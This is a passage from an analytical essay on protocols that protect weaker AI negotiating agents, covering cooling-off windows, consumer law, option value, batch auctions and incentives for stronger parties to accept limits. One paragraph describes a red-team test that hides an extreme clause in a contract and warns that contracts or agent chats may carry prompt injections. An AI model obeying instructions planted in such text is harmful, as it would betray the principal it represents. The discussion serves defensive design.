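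Under a policy associated with its vice-president Lemuel Boulware, General Electric researched what its workers wanted, presented an offer that it described as fair and firm, and advertised the offer directly to employees. It would change its terms only if the union produced new information. In 1964, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the company had failed to bargain in good faith during its 1960 talks with the electrical workers' union, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1969. The court considered the company's conduct as a whole and did not outlaw firm offers. The company had also withheld information from the union, bypassed the national negotiators to approach local branches, and publicized its position so heavily that it could hardly retreat.

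A checking layer can't easily make this kind of judgement from a single negotiation. Asking for reasons would not help much, because a language model can produce plausible reasons for any price with very little computation. Requiring each counter-offer to move by a minimum amount rewards exaggerated openings, much as the midpoint rule does with sealed bids. If a seller opens at $80 and a buyer at $40, and both close the gap at the same rate, they meet at $60. If the seller opens at $100 instead, they meet at $70.

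Unlike a labour board, a platform that hosts the agents can rerun the same negotiation with different counter-offers to see whether an agent's price ever responds. An agent that moved its price by a cent would pass, so the platform would need to set a minimum change. It would also need to exempt shops that charge every customer the same published price, since their agents would fail the test without exploiting anyone's weakness in bargaining.

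## Cooling-off windows

Sealed bids, staged drafts and forced counter-offers all apply before the agents have a deal. A cooling-off window applies afterwards, and for a set time it lets a party withdraw at little or no cost. Whoever designs one has to make four choices:

- who may withdraw, which can be both sides or only one
- how long the right lasts, and what starts the clock
- what withdrawal costs
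- what happens to the price meanwhile, including whether the parties may renegotiate it

A cooling-off window begins after signing, and the deal stands unless somebody cancels it. During a pause before signing, neither side has committed itself yet, so either agent can still change its price, and there is no deal unless both sign.

In 1968, the U.S. House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking a security interest in a borrower's home. House and Senate negotiators replaced this requirement with a right to cancel within three business days afterwards, and gave no reason for the change in their report (Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*).

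### What an agent can do with the time

Cooling-off laws are based on the assumption that people decide better once a salesperson has left. A language model does not calm down with time, so an agent that rereads the same contract with the same instructions a day later will probably reach the same judgement. The window therefore helps only if something new happens during it.

The simplest addition is an automatic check against the principal's limits, though that can also run before the agent accepts. Other reviews take longer or need the finished contract.

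Review by a stronger model can catch problems in a contract's wording. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes a safety test in which a scripted buyer offers the full asking price but inserts an extreme term into the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. That contract would pass a check of the price alone. The stronger model needs to read the contract only once, so a principal who can't afford a flagship model for the whole negotiation might still pay for one review. The reviewer should not take instructions from the contract or the agents' conversation, since either could contain a prompt injection.

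A cooling-off window gives the agent time to collect other offers or look up recent sales, which can show whether a better price was available. A price limit or a careful reading of the deal can't show this. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A seller who would take $30 has no reason to object to $38 without knowing what similar bikes sell for.

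The principal may also know things that the agent doesn't. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He could have spotted the mistake at once, but the agents closed deals without asking anyone. Anthropic says this is not how agents should work in the real world.

Human approval is harder to provide in bulk. At two minutes each, reading 1,000 contracts would take more than 33 hours. A firm could send only large or unusual contracts to a person, but someone would have to decide what counts as unusual.

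### A thousand contracts

Liang and Xu found a 19.2% rate of loss-making contracts among their weakest models. At that rate, an automatic profit check on both sides would flag 192 of 1,000 contracts, which the losing principals could then void. The check would flag six at the middle tier's rate of 0.6% and none at the flagships' rate. Liang and Xu deliberately left approval steps and human sign-off out of their experiments, so these rates describe agents without such safeguards.

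The other 808 contracts pass, however unequal they are. If each one is like the earlier $72 camera sale, in which the seller gains $32 and the buyer $8, the check leaves a $24 difference in each, or $19,392 in total.

Even a buyer who sees that the deal is unequal may have no reason to withdraw. In the example sale, neither party has anyone else to trade with, so the buyer would lose a gain of $8 by cancelling. The window can improve the buyer's share only if there is another seller or the first one will renegotiate.

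Voiding a contract can also waste money. In the earlier contract for 40 units at $2,400, cancelling would save the buyer an expected loss of $239.37 but destroy the $960.63 surplus. Lowering the payment to $1,680.32 would instead split that surplus, giving each party about $480. A window that allows a new price can therefore be worth more than one that only allows cancellation, although the weaker agent has to negotiate with the same opponent again.

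A cooling-off window cannot help when an agent fails to reach a deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini closed 32.6% of its deals at a loss and failed to reach a deal in 66% of cases, compared with 33% to 35% for every other agent. A profit check would address only the loss-making deals.

A program also can't detect every loss by subtracting a cost from a price. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. None of the contracts included clauses for changed circumstances, and agents struggled most when outcomes were highly uncertain. To check a contract with uncertain outcomes, a program has to estimate how likely each outcome is, and a poor estimate could lead it to reject a good deal.

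### How people respond to delay

If a cooling-off window relies on human approval, evidence about how people respond to offers is relevant. Much of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing, but people often refuse low offers.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students divide €10 in pairs. Half of the responders answered at once, while the others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Those who waited accepted 66% of €1 offers and 75% of €2 offers, compared with none and 16% among those who answered at once.

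The delay helped responders who had already received a low offer, because accepting even €1 left them with more than rejecting it. But it also made low offers more profitable for proposers. Without the delay, an even split was the proposer's best choice. At the acceptance rates after the delay, a proposer who offers €1 or €2 averages about €6, more than the €5 left by an even split.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a longer delay with 1,250 people online. Proposers divided €10 and could offer responders either €5 or €2. Responders accepted or refused, then learned that they could change their decision 24 hours later. When the payoffs were tickets for €500 lottery prizes, refusals of the €2 offer fell from 27.7% to 20.5%. When the payoffs were cash, refusals fell only from 42.6% to 39.4%, which could easily be chance.

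Some of their responders had already said yes, like a party in a cooling-off window. Of the 135 who had accepted the €2 offer across both versions, nine withdrew, while 20 of the 71 who had refused it changed their minds and accepted. Time to reflect mostly made people more willing to take an unequal deal. A human approver who would angrily reject a $72 camera today may accept it tomorrow, and a seller who expects this can ask for more.

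Buyers in real markets rarely withdraw either. Sovern and three assistants surveyed American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, in 2010. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Among those that never mentioned the right aloud, 53% reported no cancellations, compared with 27% of those that did mention it. One business said it avoided the subject because mentioning it might "induce a cancellation".

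These are businesses' own estimates, and only about one in ten of those contacted took part. Low use could also mean that the right works. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggests that sellers may offer better deals because customers can cancel. But sellers have little reason to do this if hardly anyone cancels.

An Australian experiment supports the less favourable reading. *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* (Harrison) reports that people with a cooling-off period did not switch even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. *New research shows* (Consumer Action Law Centre, 2016) argues that requiring buyers to opt in may protect them far better. The centre, an advocacy group, commissioned the experiment,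 so it had an interest in the result.

An AI agent doesn't forget deadlines or feel awkward about cancelling, so it might use its right to cancel much more often than people do. But if the agent leaves the decision to its principal, the principal first has to notice a problem. Project Deal participants rated deals made by the weaker model as fair as those made by the stronger one, so a window alone would probably not have led many of them to withdraw. A platform could show principals comparable prices and let a deal lapse unless they confirmed it, though busy principals would then lose some good deals.

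### Legal models

Cooling-off laws already address something like a capability gap. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* describes their purpose as protecting consumers against sellers with superior skill and knowledge. The American and European versions make different choices:

| | US rule on door-to-door sales | US Truth in Lending Act | EU Consumer Rights Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
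| Main coverage | Sales at the buyer's home and certain other places | Many loans secured on a borrower's home, but not to buy it | Most consumer purchases online, by phone or at home |
| Who may withdraw | Buyer | Borrower | Consumer |
| How long | Three business days | Three business days | Fourteen days |
| Start of the clock | The sale | The deal or the required disclosures, whichever is later | Delivery for goods, the contract for services |
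| Cost of withdrawing | None | None | Often the cost of returning the goods |

When a cooling-off period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the Federal Trade Commission, whose door-to-door rule gave buyers three days to cancel. None of those who had bought from door-to-door sellers reported using the right to cancel, and 81.8% said their goods arrived after the three days had passed. The European period for goods starts on delivery, so buyers can inspect them before deciding whether to cancel. An agent that reviews only the contract could finish before delivery, but it would miss defects in the goods, such as a scratched lens.

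Since 19 June 2026, another EU directive has required traders who sell to consumers through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function wherever the right of withdrawal applies. The trader must keep it easy to find and available throughout the withdrawal period, and acknowledge each withdrawal. The law makes cancelling easier for people, and a clearly labelled button is also easy for software to use. A buyer's agent could cancel as soon as a purchase fails review, if the site allows agents.

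None of these rights would protect two private people trading a used camera, or two companies negotiating a supply contract. A platform that wanted a cooling-off window for such deals would have to write it into its own terms.

### The value of a free exit

A right to withdraw is an option, and options are worth money. Suppose similar cameras sell for $60 today and will sell for either $50 or $70 tomorrow, with equal probability. A buyer who values a camera at more than $70 agrees to pay $60 and may cancel tomorrow. If the market price falls, the buyer cancels and buys another camera for $50. If it rises, the buyer keeps the deal. This is what the buyer ends up paying under different rules:

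| Who may withdraw | Market falls to $50 | Market rises to $70 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Buyer, free of charge | $50 | $60 | $55 |
| Buyer, for a $4 fee | $54 | $60 | $57 |
| Both, and both use the right | $50 | $70 | $60 |
| Both, but only the buyer uses it | $50 | $60 | $55 |

The last row shows how the window can help the stronger party. Both sides have the same right, but only the buyer's agent watches the market. The buyer gains $5 on average and the seller loses $5, so the window creates a surplus gap of $10.

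Sellers who expect cancellations will also raise their prices. Suppose only buyers may withdraw, and half of them have agents that cancel and buy again at $50 whenever the market falls, which happens half the time. To receive $60 on average, the seller has to charge $63.33. Buyers with attentive agents then pay $56.67 on average, while buyers with weaker agents pay $63.33, which is more than they would pay without the window.

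A seller might also refund the few buyers who complain and keep overcharging the rest. Sovern quotes Rekaiti and Van den Bergh (2000), who warn that a business can profit from low quality if only a minority of customers cancel. If that minority consists of people with better agents, the window doesn't protect buyers with weaker agents, who need it more.

More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question on cost said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little, though this may be because so few customers used it. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* lists delay, paperwork and moral hazard among the drawbacks, and *Cooling-Off Hot Deals* warns that some online shoppers already overuse their right to return goods. Agents that compare prices every minute could make such overuse routine. European law gives no right to cancel purchases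 whose price depends on financial market fluctuations outside the trader's control, where that right would be most valuable.

A shorter window reduces the option's value. If prices move randomly, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so it is about 21 times smaller over ten minutes than over three days. Ten minutes is enough for an automatic check and a second opinion from another model, but not for most human approvals. A fee also discourages cancellations, but with a $10 fee, a principal would lose more by cancelling a deal that loses $8 than by keeping it.

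Renegotiation is another risk, because a seller who agrees to $60 has shown that its cost is probably no higher. A strong buyer's agent could withdraw, offer $50 and repeat this until the seller refuses. To prevent this, a platform could let a party withdraw only when the price breaks a limit it registered before the talks. But a buyer willing to pay $80 could register $55 and then withdraw from any deal at a higher price. The platform could respond by blocking offers above the registered limit during the talks. It would then check the price before agreement and leave the window for reviews that need more time.

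## Why a stronger party would accept limits

These protections help only if the stronger party agrees to them or somebody else imposes them, and in the example sale agreeing is expensive. A skilled buyer who faces honest sellers in sealed bidding under the midpoint rule gains $11.11 on average. The shared agent that shades for both sides would cut that by $4.08, and a fixed price of $50 would cut it by $4.86. This buyer therefore prefers rules that reward skill, although Babaioff and colleagues showed for school choice that skilled players do not always do so.

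The seller can't simply pay the buyer to agree, because either protection would gain the seller less than it would lose the buyer. An honest seller averages $3.70 in unprotected bidding, and would average $3.33 more with the shared agent or $2.55 more with the fixed price. The two sides together gain $14.81 without protection, $14.06 with the shared agent and $12.50 with the fixed price.

A payment from the seller to the buyer can work when the unprotected negotiation loses more of the potential gains from trade. If the skilled buyer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers instead, it averages $8.33 and the seller $4.17. Switching to the shared agent costs the buyer $1.30 and earns the seller $2.86 more, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off on average. They would have to agree on the payment before learning their own figures, because a seller who already knew that its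 cost was high would expect to gain too little from the sale to make the payment.

### Bargaining over the rules

The stronger agent may also win the argument about which protocol to use. Suppose the two sides have agreed to trade at a fixed price but not on what it should be, and the buyer's agent gets the price that suits the buyer best, $33.33. The gap between the two sides' gains is then half what it was in unprotected bidding, but only because the buyer gains less, and the seller earns no more than before.

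Whether the stronger party would accept limits depends largely on what happens if the parties can't agree on a protocol. If they fall back on unprotected bidding, the buyer can reject every proposal and still average $11.11. If they don't trade, a refusal costs the buyer as well as the seller. If they fall back on the $50 price, the buyer needs the seller's consent to use anything else, and a seller who understands the figures has no reason to give it.

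Somebody other than the two agents has to choose this default, since otherwise the agents would need another protocol for choosing it. A weak agent can defend a good default by following a single instruction never to leave it, but a persuasive opponent might talk it out of doing so. To prevent this, a platform could accept a waiver only from the principal, or have both sides submit their preferred protocols secretly and apply the default unless the choices match.

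### Sellers who stay away

The buyer has a reason to offer protection if sellers would otherwise refuse to take part. Suppose a share x of sellers stays away from unprotected bidding, and all of them would return under a protected protocol. The buyer's average gain without protection falls to $11.11 × (1 − x). It therefore prefers:

- the shared agent when 11.11 × (1 − x) is less than 7.03, so x must exceed 1 − 7.03/11.11, or 37%
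- the fixed price when 11.11 × (1 − x) is less than 6.25, so x must exceed 1 − 6.25/11.11, or 44%

These thresholds assume that sellers leave at random, which is generous to the argument. The sellers with the highest costs gain least from bidding and would probably leave first. Those with costs above $66.67 never sell to a skilled buyer anyway, because its bids stop there, so a third of all sellers could leave without costing the buyer anything. If only sellers with costs up to some amount m remain, the buyer's average gain is:

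11.11 × (1 − (1 − m/66.67)³)

This falls to $7.03 when m is about $19, and to $6.25 when m is about $16. So if the sellers with the highest costs leave first, 81% of sellers have to leave before the buyer prefers the shared agent, and 84% before it prefers the fixed price.

Sellers also have to notice that they are losing before they will leave, and Project Deal participants with the weaker model showed little sign of noticing. Anthropic reports that 46% of participants who answered the question would pay for a similar service. It does not break that figure down by model, but nothing in the survey suggests that people with weaker agents were about to leave.

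A business could detect a shortfall that a household can't, because it negotiates more often. An honest seller gains $3.33 less on average than a seller would in a negotiation between two skilled bargainers. Its gain also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about $6.93, because two-thirds of its negotiations end without a sale. After about 17 negotiations, the shortfall would be twice the standard error, a common sign that a difference is not due to chance. Someone selling one used camera will never reach that number, but a shop that sells 50 a week could reach it within days and detect the shortfall, provided that it records failed talks and knows what equally capable agents would earn.

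Better tools could make the threat to leave more credible. Pattison and colleagues suggest that users' own agents could compare standard terms, identify common grievances and coordinate complaints or a mass departure. The stronger party would then risk losing many sellers at once instead of the few who happened to notice the problem. This works only if the platform allows such agents.

### Not knowing who will be stronger

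A party might accept limits because it does not know who will have the better agent next year, but in the camera example this would not persuade a risk-neutral party, which cares only about its average gain. The figures are the same if the roles are reversed, so a party with even odds of being the stronger side would average $7.41 in unprotected bidding (half of $11.11 plus half of $3.70). With protection it would get less, either $7.03 or $6.25.

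With even odds, each party expects half of the total gain, so this argument supports only protocols that increase the total. If weak agents' mistakes reduced the $14.81 total by more than about 5%, the shared agent would be a better choice, and if they reduced it by more than about 16%, the fixed price would be too. A shared agent could also raise the total. If it found an extra $10 of value, such as faster delivery, in each of the 28.1% of negotiations that end in a sale, the total would rise from $14.06 to $16.87, or about $8.44 for each side.

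Whether a party accepts limits also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be the stronger one. If it puts that probability at q, it expects to average $3.70 + $7.41 × q without protection, so it accepts the shared agent only if q is below 45% and the fixed price only if q is below 34%. If the two sides can't be equally strong, their true probabilities of being stronger add up to 100%, so both would accept only if at least one underestimated its chances. A firm that has just paid for a better agent is more likely to overestimate them.

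Risk aversion can change the answer. Suppose a small supplier's whole income comes from such sales, and halving its income would hurt it as much as doubling it would help. Over many sales luck evens out, but the supplier doesn't know whether it will average $11.11 or $3.70. It would value this prospect the same as a guaranteed $6.42, the square root of 11.11 × 3.70. It would accept the shared agent but still refuse the fixed price. For a large company that sells a few cameras, the amounts are too small for risk aversion to matter.

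This reasoning also holds only if the parties commit before they know who is stronger. Once the buyer has the better agent, the buyer again compares $11.11 with $7.03. A trade association whose members both buy and sell could adopt a common protocol early, but it would have to prevent members from leaving as soon as they gained an advantage.

### When both sides pay to keep up

Limits become more attractive if the stronger party has to keep spending to stay ahead. Suppose an upgrade that makes an honest agent shade as well as possible costs $2 per negotiation. After that cost, a party's average gain in unprotected bidding depends on what the other side does:

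| This party's choice | Other side keeps a basic agent | Other side upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a basic agent | $8.33 | $3.70 |
| Upgrade for $2 | $9.11 | $5.03 |

Each side earns more by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and earn $5.03 each. They would earn more with the shared agent ($7.03 each) or the fixed price ($6.25 each), neither of which requires an upgrade.

A party that expects to keep its lead still refuses limits, because it earns $9.11 against a basic agent. It prefers the shared agent only if it thinks the chance of the other side matching its upgrade is above 51%, and it prefers the fixed price only if it thinks that chance is above 70%. The $2 upgrade cost is also high for sealed bidding, because the rule for shading bids fits in one line. A costly race is more likely in open-ended bargaining, where skill is harder to buy.

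For example, most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for $100.01, and public news then raises its value to $100.10. The firm tries to cancel while its rivals try to buy. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival makes 9 cents. With five equally fast firms, the one that made the offer loses four times out of five, so it protects itself by offering worse prices to ordinary investors.

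Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single price. Rivals reacting to the same news would then be treated as arriving together and have to outbid each other, which would drive the price up to $100.10. Being a microsecond faster would gain a trader nothing, so the exchange wouldn't have to limit anyone's computers or cables.

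The savings could be substantial. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), Aquilina and colleagues found that these races account for about 20% of trading in the shares of Britain's FTSE 100 companies. The races act like a tax of half a basis point, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. In the 2015 model, firms spend the whole prize on getting faster, but in richer models they keep some of it as profit.

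Experts disagree about whether batching has helped in practice. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that traders' losses to better-informed or faster opponents then rose substantially, although a fall in other trading costs offset part of the increase. Trading volume also rose, probably because of races for speed. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports narrower gaps between buying and selling prices and more stable prices after the same change. The firm is a market maker, so it has an interest in the answer. The pandemic also disturbed trading during the switch, and the firm used Hong Kong's exchange as a comparison to allow for this.

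Batching also makes everybody wait. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) models three kinds of market and ranks batch auctions last for overall welfare, behind ordinary exchanges and "dark pools", which hide the orders waiting to trade. Urgent traders lose time, and some orders go unfilled when there are more buyers than sellers at the chosen price. The ranking holds only under certain conditions, such as orders arriving at a moderate rate. If a batch runs every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, which would hardly matter to two agents selling a camera.

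High-speed trading is an imperfect comparison for bargaining, because a trader who reacts to public news a microsecond sooner creates almost nothing of value, while a more capable negotiator can add to the surplus.

### Why exchanges did not adopt the remedy

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) explains why exchanges may not end the race, even though it wastes so much money that ending it should attract customers. American exchanges charge an average of only $0.0001 per share to each side of a trade. They earn much more by selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. The three main exchange groups earned an estimated $675–790 million from these sales in 2015.

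Suppose there are three exchanges and six fast trading firms, and the races are worth $100 million a year. In the model, the exchanges together can collect at most $30 million of this by selling speed, or $10 million each if they share it equally. If one exchange switches to batch auctions, investors move to it for the better prices, and it can charge them at least $83 million a year. But once a second exchange copies it, competition drives the fees to zero, and the exchanges can no longer make money by selling speed.

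At 5% interest, $10 million a year forever is worth about $200 million today. The exchange that switches would need a head start of about two and a half years to earn that much. Without a head start that long, all three are better off leaving the market as it is, even though each could make more money for a while by switching alone.

Investors could in principle set up their own exchange, but half a basis point is too little for any one of them to bother. Across the world's stock markets it adds up to about $5 billion a year, which matters a great deal to the few firms that share it.

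The history mostly fits this account. In 2017, the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a tiny market share and little speed to sell, proposed a delay that would have given trading firms time to cancel outdated offers. Larger exchanges objected. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how IEX, a newer exchange, delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. But Budish, Lee and Shim note that IEX's design deals with only some of the races.

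Optional auctions have done better. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), reports that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while frequent batch auctions and some other methods grew. Better Finance (2026), an investors' group, cites ESMA figures showing that continuous trading on the main regulated exchanges fell from about 35% to 27% of turnover. *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), from the trading firm Virtu, puts periodic auctions at 13% of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in April 2026, and continuous trading at 52%. Cboe's *Market Metrics that Matter* (2026) describes auctions on one of its US exchanges that last up to a tenth of a second and put size and price before speed.

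These auctions run alongside continuous trading, so traders who want speed can still buy it elsewhere. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly offer a protected market alongside an open one. But an investor's broker can compare prices across exchanges automatically, while a seller with a weak agent may not know which market pays better.

Marketplaces may also have the exchanges' conflict of interest. A company that sells premium negotiating agents would lose revenue if it adopted a protocol that made its basic and premium agents equally good. A marketplace that sells no agents and charges a flat fee per completed sale has less reason to resist such a protocol. In the example sale, 33.3% of negotiations succeed without protection, 28.1% with the shared agent and 25% at the fixed price. If the lack of protection drove sellers away at random, the marketplace would prefer the shared agent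 once 16% of them had left, and the fixed price once 25% had. The skilled buyer's thresholds are much higher, at 37% and 44%.

### Repeat dealing and reputation

A buyer who deals with the same seller many times has to weigh today's gain against the risk of losing the relationship. Suppose a seller notices its shortfall after 17 unprotected negotiations and leaves for good. The buyer has earned about $189 by then. The buyer would need 27 negotiations to earn as much with the shared agent, or 31 with the fixed price. If protection makes the relationship last longer than that, and the buyer can't easily find another seller, the buyer earns more by accepting it.

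This is the most promising private incentive for firms that trade with each other every week. It does little for one-off sales, or for a large platform with a steady supply of new sellers. It also fails if the seller never measures its results, because the buyer can then exploit the seller indefinitely.

Reputation could give a buyer the same incentive when dealing with strangers, if future sellers learned how it had treated earlier ones. But outsiders can't tell from a price alone whether a buyer exploited a weak agent. A price of $56 leaves a seller $36 of profit if its cost is $20, but only $1 if its cost is $55. Outsiders can more easily see which protocol a buyer uses, so a buyer could build a reputation for always trading through a neutral shared agent or at published prices. A platform that keeps signed records of each negotiation could confirm this without revealing either side's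 reservation price.

The buyer could also exploit such a reputation. A firm might advertise its fixed price as protection against clever agents while setting it at $33.33, the price that suits the firm best. To show good faith, buyers would have to publish how they choose the price as well as that it is fixed.

### Contracts that courts will enforce

A stronger party may accept a fairer procedure to reduce the risk that a court later cancels the deal. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one with very one-sided terms that came out of an unfair bargaining process. A bad price alone is rarely enough. A buyer that agreed to pay $72 for a camera it valued at $80 still gained from the deal and would have little hope of escaping it.

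European Union law lets consumers challenge unfair terms that a business wrote in advance and did not negotiate individually. But courts generally can't review whether the price is fair if the contract states it in plain language, so the rule is more useful against a hidden fee or a harsh cancellation clause than against skilful haggling. A business might argue that a term produced by two bargaining agents was individually negotiated, which would take it outside the rule.

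The weaker agent's mistakes create a greater legal risk for the other side. American courts may let a party out of a contract it based on a serious mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know about the mistake. In the earlier contract for 40 units, the buyer's agent wrote that it expected a small profit from a deal that would lose money. If the seller's agent recognized the error and stayed silent, its logs could contain a record of that. The seller would then have a reason to accept an automatic check for loss-making contracts, since a valid contract at a lower price may be worth more than a disputed one.

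For small sales, the risk of a legal challenge would have to be very large to change the buyer's choice of protocol. If a successful challenge only took away the buyer's gain, the thresholds would be the same as for sellers who stay away, and courts would have to cancel 37% of the buyer's sales before it preferred the shared agent. Legal costs and bad publicity would lower that figure, but few people sue over something like a used camera. The incentive to accept limits is stronger for a supply contract worth millions.

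### Platform rules and public regulation

A platform doesn't need each strong party's consent to a negotiation protocol if it makes the protocol a condition of entry. Platforms already use their terms of service to keep agents out, and Pattison and colleagues report that an American court upheld such bans in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. A platform could use the same contractual power to require the agents it admits to use its protocol.

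Enforcing a protocol would be easier than keeping agents out. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers soon find a way around each new barrier. An agent that gets around a barrier has the access it wanted. But if a platform's software executes sales only at a posted price, a disguised agent still has to accept or refuse that price like everyone else. A strong buyer could try to persuade the seller to complete the sale elsewhere, so the platform would also have to restrict private contact before the deal.

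A rule that applies to every firm also removes a firm's fear of falling behind its rivals. If only one camera dealer gives up unprotected bidding, it loses $4.08 per negotiation while its competitors lose nothing. If every dealer has to use the shared agent, they all pay more for used cameras and can probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. A dealer that would refuse to accept the limit alone might therefore support it for the whole market.

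Platforms have their own reasons for choosing one rule over another. Sharp and colleagues describe the companies that control access to data, software and payments as gatekeepers whose rules can widen or narrow the benefits of agents. A marketplace that also sells its own goods might choose a fixed price that favours sellers, or reserve the best agent for itself. The platform is then another strong party, and its users have to rely on competition or regulation to restrain it.

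Budish, Lee and Shim distinguish a mandate, which would force every stock exchange to adopt a new design, from a "push", which would only make it worthwhile for one exchange to go first. A regulator could give that push by cutting the legal cost of starting an exchange. IEX, for example, raised over $100 million before it won approval in 2016. The regulator could also forbid rivals to copy the new design for a time, and Budish, Lee and Shim roughly estimate that one to two years of exclusivity might be enough. In 2019, the SEC, the American securities regulator, invited new designs for thinly traded shares, named batch auctions as one possibility and signalled that it might grant this kind of exclusivity.

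A push works only if customers can find the better market. In the model, investors move to it at once because their orders automatically go to the best price, partly due to SEC rules. In 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal two of those rules, including Rule 611, which generally prevents trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. It argues that the rules have made the market more complex and that the technology for routing orders has advanced. If brokers keep searching for the best price even when no rule requires it, an exchange with a better design could still win customers. Sellers with weak AI agents have no equivalent service, so a regulator that wanted to give their marketplaces a push would also have to make results comparable, for instance by requiring marketplaces to publish average prices for similar goods by type of agent.

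A mandate would not depend on sellers noticing anything, but it is harder to justify by efficiency alone. In the example sale, the shared agent lowers the total gain by 75 cents and the fixed price lowers it by $2.31. A regulator would need to show either that the two sides waste more than that loss on competing agents, or that a more equal split is worth the loss. For the shared agent, the waste avoided would only have to exceed 38 cents per side.
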